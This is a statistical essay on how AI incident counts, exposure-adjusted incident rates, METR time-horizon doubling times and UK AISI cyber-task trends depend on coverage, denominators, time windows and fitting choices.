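| Lack of capability | 70 (30%) | 91 (25%) | +30% |
| Everything else | 163 (70%) | 271 (75%) | +66% |
| All incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% |

In this example, the share of capability failures falls by a sixth while their number rises by 21. A category's share falls whenever the category grows more slowly than the total. With the total up 55%, the number of capability failures would fall only if their share dropped by more than 36%, from 30% to below about 19%. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Because these labels describe shares, a declining theme may still have more incidents each year.

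A change in composition can make the total's growth rate rise even when no category's growth rate does. If half of 100 incidents are in a category that doubles every year and half are in one that never grows, the total rises by 50% in the first year, 67% in the second and 80% in the third, because the fast-growing category makes up more of it each year. This could be happening in the AI Incident Database, where much of the recent growth comes from deepfakes and scams, so an analyst should check for it before claiming that AI harms in general are speeding up.

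Incidents are harder to count by severity than by type. The MIT AI Risk Repository places 4% of the 2025 incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" class, a share that has risen every year since 2022. That is about 14 of 362 incidents, so a few entries could change the trend. The class also reflects which uses of AI the law bans, which makes it a poor measure of how serious the harm was.

Estimating the number of harms instead of counting incidents can make a trend depend on one or two entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They also had a language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry represented, and that total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI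 statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The estimate therefore rose mostly because OpenAI chose to publish a number, though the sixfold rise in entries doesn't measure the scale of the problem either.

### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm has to pass before it adds one to a count:

- Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
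- Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral will probably pass all six. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may fail several, because no single applicant can see the pattern and no journalist writes about it.

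Coverage, the share of harms that pass all six stages, is the product of the shares that pass each one. If 68% of harms pass each stage, coverage is 10%, and if 73% do, it is 15%. Improvements too small to notice at any single stage can therefore raise the count by half.

Low coverage doesn't distort growth rates if it stays constant, because it cancels out of the ratio between two years. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The table starts with 2,000 harms in the first year and shows what happens when coverage changes.

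| Harms | Coverage | Recorded incidents | Recorded growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 3,000 | 10% → 10% | 200 → 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 → 2,000 | 10% → 15% | 200 → 300 | 50% | 0% |
| 2,000 → 1,500 | 10% → 15% | 200 → 225 | 12.5% | −25% |
| 2,000 → 3,000 | 10% → 6.7% | 200 → 200 | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, harms are flat, but the database's incident count still grows by 50%, with a doubling time of about 20 months. That is close to the AI Incident Database's actual rise from 2024 to 2025. The first and second rows can't be told apart from the counts alone.

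There is good evidence that coverage has changed, at least at the capture stage. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents by May 2024. Atherton alone accounted for 23%. His share has since at least doubled, so the way the database collects incidents changed during the years when its count grew fastest. An analyst therefore can't assume that coverage stayed constant, though this doesn't prove that it rose, since he may partly have replaced contributors who left.

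Rising coverage can't explain growth forever, because coverage can't exceed 100%. If it started at 10% and rose by half each year, it would reach that limit in less than six years. The AI Incident Database's count roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. A rise in coverage from 10% to 39% could explain all of that growth without any increase in harms, but that rise seems implausibly large for three years, so harms have probably grown as well. How much of the growth is real depends on how coverage changed at each stage, which neither database measures.

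## Incidents per unit of AI use

People used AI more in 2025 than in 2024, so the AI Incident Database's count would probably have risen from 233 even if each use had stayed just as risky. The count measures the amount of reported harm, so to learn how risky AI is to use, an analyst has to divide it by a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened.

The incident count grew by a factor of 1.55. If use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78). If use grew by 22%, incidents per use rose by about 27% (1.55 / 1.22 ≈ 1.27). On the logarithmic scale, subtracting the growth rate of use from that of incidents gives 0.441 − 0.693 = −0.252 in the first case and 0.441 − 0.199 = 0.242 in the second. Incidents per use fell if use grew by more than 55%, and rose if it grew by less.

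### How much did use grow?

Measures that count users show modest growth. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, up 10 percentage points in a year. Among firms in OECD countries, the share using AI rose from 14.2% in 2024 to 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis of web traffic in 37 countries, estimates that visitors to the three main chatbot sites rose from 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later.

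The volume of AI use grew far more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records, which show that users on consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) counts tokens, the short chunks of text that AI models read and write. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and about 480 trillion a month a year later.

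| Measure of use | Growth factor | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | 1.22 | +27% |
| Firms using AI | 1.42 | +9% |
| Visitors to chatbot sites | 1.56 | about 0% |
| ChatGPT messages | 5.8 | −73% |
| Google's tokens | 49 | −97% |

Depending on how AI use is measured, the same 362 incidents mean that incidents per unit of use rose by a quarter, stayed the same or fell by a factor of about 30. The Poisson error in incident growth is only about 8%, whereas growth in use differs by up to a factor of 40 between measures.

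The time windows don't match exactly. A yearly count is centred on midyear, so the May and June figures fit a comparison of 2024 with 2025 quite well. The web traffic figures run from January to January, so they describe growth about half a year later. But no realignment of the windows would close the gap between 1.22 and 49.

Most of the gap comes from existing users using AI more. Someone who asked a chatbot one question a month in 2024 and fifty in 2025 counts as one user in both years, so incidents per user can rise just because each user does more. The share of people who use AI also can't exceed 100%. The American share is 54.6%, so it can grow by at most another 83%. After that, incidents per user would grow about as fast as the incident count, regardless of any change in safety.

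Token counts, by contrast, can overstate growth in AI use. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* points to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. One such model, Gemini Flash 2.5, reportedly uses about 17 times as many tokens as its previous version. If it gave the same dangerous advice as that version, incidents per token would fall by 94% without any improvement in safety. The monthly total can also change sharply. Ending the window in June 2025 instead of May would raise the growth factor from 49 to 101.

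Messages are probably the best of the five units for chatbots, since a chatbot can do harm in any message. But the mix of messages changed. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. If much of the extra use is low-risk, such as asking for recipes, incidents per message fall even if no type of use becomes safer.

The number of messages is a poor denominator for the AI Incident Database as a whole, because many of its incidents involve deepfakes, whose victims may never have used AI. A sensible rate for deepfake incidents would divide by the number of fake videos made or the number of people who saw them, but nobody publishes either figure.

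### The insurers' two indices

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) tries to avoid choosing a single measure by averaging several. The paper is about insuring AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human oversight, and its lead author works for a company that offers such insurance. It uses public data for 2023 to 2025 to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

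The incident index has four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models)
- an average of three OpenAI disclosures: notices received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- an average of two Anthropic disclosures: banned accounts, and reports to the same centre
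- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which the authors kept 173 from a George Washington University database

The usage index has five:

- monthly users of Google's Gemini
- weekly users of ChatGPT
- daily ChatGPT messages
- tokens processed across providers
- business spending on access to AI models, which counts twice because the other four mostly reflect consumers

Trout and colleagues divide each series by its own 2023 value and take the arithmetic mean within each index.

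| | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage index | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of use | 0.196 | −56% |

So incidents almost quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years, which is a halving every ten months.

Trout and colleagues checked whether the fall depended on one source by recalculating the ratio without each series in turn. It still fell, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures, most of which have no usable 2023 data.

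These checks also show that the indices don't behave like plain means. If the incident index were a plain mean of four series that all start at 1, the series would add up to 15.1 in 2025 (4 × 3.77). Without the AI Incident Database, the mean of the other three is 5.94, so they add up to 17.8, and the database's series would have to be −2.7. The usage index has the same inconsistency. The likely cause is the series with no 2023 value, which can't start at 1 as the method requires. Comparing individual pairs of series still gives the same direction of result. For example, the database's generative AI incidents roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold. But I'd treat the 80% as a rough figure.

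The best-matched pair gives a much smaller fall, of about 12%. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Both come from the same company, although two of the three moderation figures cover only the EU. The result also depends on Trout and colleagues' decision to exclude a one-off bulk removal of shared chat links, which made up over 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative actions in 2024. Excluding it seems right, but including it would have made the 2024 value of that figure more than five times as high and its growth correspondingly lower.

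Trout and colleagues name several biases, which pull in opposite directions:

| Bias | Effect on the index | Measured fall in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Media attention rises with AI use | Incidents grow too fast | Too small |
| Individual failures stop being news as AI becomes routine | Incidents grow too slowly | Too large |
| Companies invest in detection and find more violations | Incidents grow too fast | Too small |
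| Reasoning models use more tokens | Use grows too fast | Too large |
| Spending figures ignore falling prices per token | Use grows too slowly | Too small |

For the AI Incident Database, they suspect that the second bias heavily outweighs the first. But use grew 5.1 times as much as incidents, so for underreporting to explain the whole fall in the ratio, the share of incidents that reach the index would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level, say from 10% to 2%. That is a large drop for two years, but not impossible for failures inside businesses, which have good reasons not to disclose them.

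The series also measure different things. A banned account may represent a harm that Anthropic prevented, a database entry usually records a harm that happened, and a lawsuit is an allegation. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", which is fair given that it rests on three yearly data points.

### Crashes per mile

Automated driving has a much better denominator in miles driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Those figures imply about 185 crashes, or roughly 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, for human drivers.

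In Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier version of the analysis passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

Miles work well as a unit of use because a car can crash on any mile it drives. A mile is also the same length in 2026 as it was in 2024, whereas the work done by a token has changed. The crashes and the miles come from the same cars over the same period. A federal order requires companies to report crashes, so the count depends much less on what journalists choose to cover. Human drivers' crash rates can also be measured per mile, which gives a benchmark for comparison.

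*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Six months later the total, which then included a fifth area, was at least 58% higher. At a constant crash rate, the cumulative number of crashes would have risen by the same proportion, even though the cars had become no more dangerous.

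Even with a good denominator, the incident rate depends on which incidents are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Insurance claims offer a separate check, since people who want compensation file them whether or not the press covers the crash. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

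Some miles are also more dangerous than others. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so their crash rate may not apply to a snowy rural highway. If Waymo expanded to harder roads, its crash rate could rise without its software getting worse.

### When the count matters more

Widespread safe use of AI doesn't reduce the harm to victims or the work of the institutions that deal with it. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related lawsuits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Courts need enough judges to hear all of those cases, however much people use AI. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire also needs the incident count, but an insurer setting a price for each customer needs the number of incidents per unit of use. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest tying premiums to how much AI a customer uses.

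Rare, severe events are another reason to keep the count, because they needn't increase in proportion to routine use. Suppose there are 100 minor incidents and 2 severe ones in one year. The next year, use grows fivefold, minor incidents rise to 150 and severe ones to 4. Total incidents per use fall by 70% and severe incidents per use by 60%, although the number of severe incidents has doubled. If the extra use was mostly homework questions, it had no bearing on that increase. The number of severe events may depend more on what the most capable models can do, and on how many people want to misuse them, than on how many messages everyone else sends.

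Total losses are the product of use, incidents per use and the average loss per incident, so severity matters too. On the two indices' figures, a 5.1-fold rise in the average loss would cancel out the fall in incidents per use. Trout and colleagues don't estimate the average loss, but they think the worst losses are growing. Their examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to recent wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

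They also cite a figure from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect thousands of businesses at once, but an incident database might record it as a single entry, which would add almost nothing to that year's rate of incidents per unit of AI use.

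## Time horizons and cyber tasks: how the doubling time depends on the window

A benchmark avoids most of the problems with incident counts. The testers give every model the same tasks, so the score doesn't depend on what journalists cover or how many people use AI. But the measured growth rate still depends on which models the analyst includes in the trend. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for its time horizon series, and the longest was more than twice the shortest, mainly because the trends started in different years.

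### From tasks to a doubling time

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives examples of how long tasks take a skilled human. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip takes 8 hours.

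Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit gives values for h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and GPT-5 usually works several times faster.

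To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line by least squares:

ln h = a + g × release date

The slope g is the growth rate, so a slope of 1.93 a year means a doubling time of 131 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days (95% range 171 to 249) for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

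### One series, three windows

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The last column below shows what the longest horizon in that release, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would become after one year at each growth rate.

| Models released since | Doubling time | 95% range | g (a year) | Factor a year | 320 minutes, one year on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
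| 2019 | 196 days | not published | 1.29 | 3.6 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 1.93 | 6.9 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | not published | 2.86 | 17.4 | 93 hours |

The first row mixes old and new estimates, because METR kept the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models. The published range in the second row corresponds to projections of 26 to 57 hours, and the other two projections fall outside that range.

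The first and last projections differ by a factor of almost five after one year and would differ by a factor of about 23 after two. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of 167 working hours, or about a month of work, as a milestone. If growth continues from Opus 4.5's horizon, a model would reach that milestone in July 2028 on the trend since 2019, September 2027 on the trend since 2023, and February 2027 on the trend since 2024.

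METR's January task set couldn't have shown which projection was right, because all three are above 16 hours, and METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. It added a notice about this in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Results from the next few months didn't settle the matter either. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the three trends implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a measured horizon of 12 hours for the model, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. The model was therefore above all three trends or close to the slowest, depending on whether those tasks were included, and either choice is defensible.

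### Why short windows are unstable

Models don't lie exactly on the line. If they scatter around it with a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, the slope's standard error is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. For n evenly spaced releases over W years, this is roughly s√12 / (W√n). Halving the window halves W, which doubles the error. It also halves n, which multiplies the error by another √2. Together these make the standard error about 2.8 times as large.

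Suppose a company releases a record-setting model every three months, the true doubling time is 131 days, and s is 0.3, so a typical model is about 35% above the line or 26% below it.

| Models in the window | Standard error of g | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (four years) | 0.065 | 123 to 140 days |
| 8 (two years) | 0.185 | 110 to 161 days |
| 4 (one year) | 0.537 | 85 to 288 days |

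With four models, the range includes both 89 and 196 days, even though the underlying pace has not changed. The real range would be even wider, because the analyst would have to estimate the scatter from the same four points.

Real releases aren't evenly spaced, and record-setting models have come out more often in recent years. If a window half as long contained just as many models, the standard error would only double. But METR's new results included just 11 record-setting models, so the line since 2024 must be fitted to few points.

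METR calculated its published range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them, while keeping the same models. The range therefore accounts for how the result might change with different tasks or attempts, but not for the chance that a company happened to release an unusually good model near the end of the window.

Choosing the window after seeing the data makes the estimated doubling time even less reliable. 2024 is a natural starting point because growth looked faster from then on. But an analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the most striking result will tend to find an acceleration even when the underlying growth rate is constant.

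Kwa and colleagues first analysed nine models from 2023 and 2024, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found a doubling time of about six months. Using only the 2024 models gave about three months. They concluded that extrapolating from such data wouldn't be robust, so they looked for a way to extend the window back to earlier models. Even their shortest tasks, which took a human about a minute, were too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3. So they wrote 66 tasks that take a human between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which let them start the trend in 2019.

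### What a long window hides

The long window has the opposite fault and responds slowly when growth really changes. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the growth rates throughout the window. With evenly spaced releases, the weight is approximately 6u(1 − u), where u is the fraction of the window that has passed. This weight is largest in the middle and zero at both ends, so the most recent growth, which is often what the reader wants to know about, counts least.

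For example, suppose horizons double every 210 days for five years, and then every 105 days for one year. The last year is a sixth of the window but gets only 7% of the weight in the fit. The growth rate has doubled, but the fitted doubling time drops only from 210 days to 196. After a second year at the faster pace, it is still about 175 days.

A trend line fitted to a long window can understate recent growth. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how AI was affecting Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A single line fitted to four years of such scores,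 with only the last year at the faster pace, would have a slope 14% above the earlier slope.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's account of that acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The long-run slope or the recent one?

One of the time horizon paper's main authors defended the long-run slope in a post for METR nine months after the paper came out. The author considered the most important result to be the doubling every six or seven months, not the horizon of any particular model. The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in timing some of them have little effect on the slope. For example, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds.

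Errors shared between models may not affect the doubling time. If METR picked tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too high, but the trend line could have the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, gives some support to this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although individual models' horizons changed much more. However, that check tested how METR timed the humans, so it doesn't address the choice of window.

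The same METR post notes that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human completion times, which affects the measurement of recent growth more than the long-run trend. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Even in the January 2026 task set, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

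The case made on LessWrong for using the recent slope is that the speed-up has now lasted too long to dismiss. METR based its 2025 estimate for 2024 models on a handful of points, but the models of 2025 stayed on the faster trend, and the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. If so, a long-run average would describe a period that is over. The LessWrong forecast is still for growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as quickly relative to their total computing budgets.

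The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 212 days for the full period and 104 days for 2024 models. Opus 4.5 provides a simple test of the two. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 56 minutes on the original tasks. From that starting point, the slower trend implied a horizon of about 137 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, and the faster trend implied about 345. METR measured 289 minutes on the same tasks. The 2024 window, which Kwa and colleagues had distrusted, gave the better forecast. However, this is only one forecast, and the range for Opus 4.5, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes both predictions.

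Part of the speed-up could come from the time-horizon scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

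The best models passed through that easy stretch during the window in which growth sped up. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour, which is a doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when horizons were all above 30 minutes, the doubling time was about 113 days. So the easy stretch may have exaggerated growth in 2024, but it doesn't explain why horizons afterwards still doubled much faster than every 196 days. Neither the 80-day nor the 113-day figure is precise, because each uses only two models.

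According to *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, Kwa guessed that the next doublings on METR's tasks would take three to four months each, but that capability on more realistic tasks would follow the long-run doubling time of seven months. This seems reasonable, because the recent slope is the better guide to the same benchmark over the next few months, and there is much less reason to trust it for other kinds of task or for several years ahead.

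### Changing the tasks

The January 2026 update also changed the trend for past periods. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 0% |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | +26% |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | +23% |

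The middle row is the change that METR called "20% more rapid" progress.

The line became steeper because the estimates for early models fell and those for later models rose. The horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Calculated from these two models alone, the doubling time drops from 172 days to 151. Models in between also contributed, as the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also estimated horizons for fewer models on the new tasks, so the two lines are fitted to slightly different sets of models.

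The trend since 2019 barely changed between the two versions, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because both use the same old estimates for the three earliest models. Those points strongly influence the slope because they are so far from the rest.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so doubling times of 165 and 131 days can each be correct for their own set of tasks. The drop from 165 days, published in 2025, to 131, published in January 2026, therefore doesn't show that progress sped up between the two dates. The January figures also predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

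The doubling time can differ by more on other task sets. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from real software projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They attributed the difference to time estimates that were too short for the easiest bugs. However, they did not find noticeably slower improvement on "messy" tasks, which resemble real work more closely, although models succeeded at them less often.

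METR has since extended its tasks again, and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgment. For instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A trend that includes such tasks measures something different from the January trend, so a different doubling time wouldn't by itself show that the pace had changed.

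Newsroom America also writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to METR's later result for models since 2023. It is easy to confuse the two when people quote a doubling time without its window.

### The UK institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a similar series for cybersecurity. The tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

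AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes how its estimates changed:

| Estimate | Doubling time | g (a year) | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 1.66 to 2.03 | 5.3 to 7.6 |

The revision raised the growth rate by 70%. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes, one year of growth would give a horizon of 45 minutes at the November rate, or 94 minutes at the February rate.

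Three months of new models probably can't explain the difference between AISI's November and February estimates. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. If the November estimate started at the same time, say in October 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.6 times by November 2025 and 3.4 times by February 2026. That means it would have more than tripled in three months. The actual jump would have to be even bigger, because a fitted line gives so little weight to the latest growth. More likely, the November estimate started earlier and included a period of slower growth. In that case, much of the apparent acceleration comes from the window.

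Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. That was sensible, because two points at the end of a short series can change its slope a lot, and these two models' time horizons are hard to estimate. AISI had only six tasks of 8 hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI could tell that both horizons were long but not how long.

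The token limit also affects the growth rate. AISI needs the limit because without it the models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. But newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so with a much higher limit, growth would probably be faster than the series shows.

AISI fitted its own line to METR's 80% horizons, starting with o1-preview in September 2024, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own result of 4.7 months, and the comparison is fair because the starting dates and success rates match. But 4.2 months is 128 days, much longer than the 89 days METR found for models since the start of 2024. The 80% threshold may not be the reason, since Kwa and colleagues had found nearly identical long-run doubling times at 50% and 80%. The later start probably explains part of the gap because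 it leaves out the jump from earlier 2024 models to o1-preview, so a shorter window doesn't always give faster growth.

By December 2026 AISI was more confident that progress had sped up. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and saying there was "no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down. The new result came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the models' horizon would have doubled in that time.

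Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

A single test can't provide a growth rate, even when models go from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. The newer models might have needed a time horizon ten times GPT-5.6 Sol's to solve Zero Energy, or one only slightly longer. AISI had left its earlier simulated networks out of its time horizon estimates because there were only two.

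## How measurement error in time horizons changes the growth rate

Every point on METR's plot is an estimate, and by 2026 the estimates for the best models were much less certain than those for older ones. An error that scales every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but overestimating only the newest models' horizons makes it too short. Most of the problems METR has found in its recent estimates affect the newest models most.

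### From pass rates to a horizon

A model attempts each of METR's 228 tasks about eight times, and METR fits the model's success curve to the results. METR chooses the values of h, the 50% horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve, that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so twenty variants of one problem count for less than twenty separate problems.

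The curve can be read at any success rate p, where the horizon is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% this is h, and at 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. With that β, the curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The slope is so shallow that going from 12-hour to 24-hour tasks lowers the predicted success rate by only ten percentage points, so a small error in the model's success rate on long tasks becomes a large error in its horizon.

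The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons also affects the measured growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 346 days before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. The doubling time between the two models is 97 days at 50% and about 123 days at 80%. The rates differ because the slope β fell from about 0.8 to 0.6, and a shallower curve puts the two horizons further apart.

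The slower rate isn't independent evidence, since both readings come from the same two fitted numbers. One of the time horizon paper's main authors noted in a METR post that a model can get better at very long tasks but end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole fitted curve.

### METR's review of its own estimates

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit and published a review of other possible errors. The fit had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the strongest models' horizons came out too high, by up to 20%. The weakest models' horizons tended to come out too low, and both effects exaggerated growth.

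The news site Aigazine reported an original estimate for Opus 4.6 of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours. A tiny change in the slope, β, can shift the estimate by this much. For a model with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the 50% horizon is 11.8 hours if β is 0.60 and 14.5 hours if β is 0.55.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. In this type of fit, a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50%. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures lower the fitted β. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

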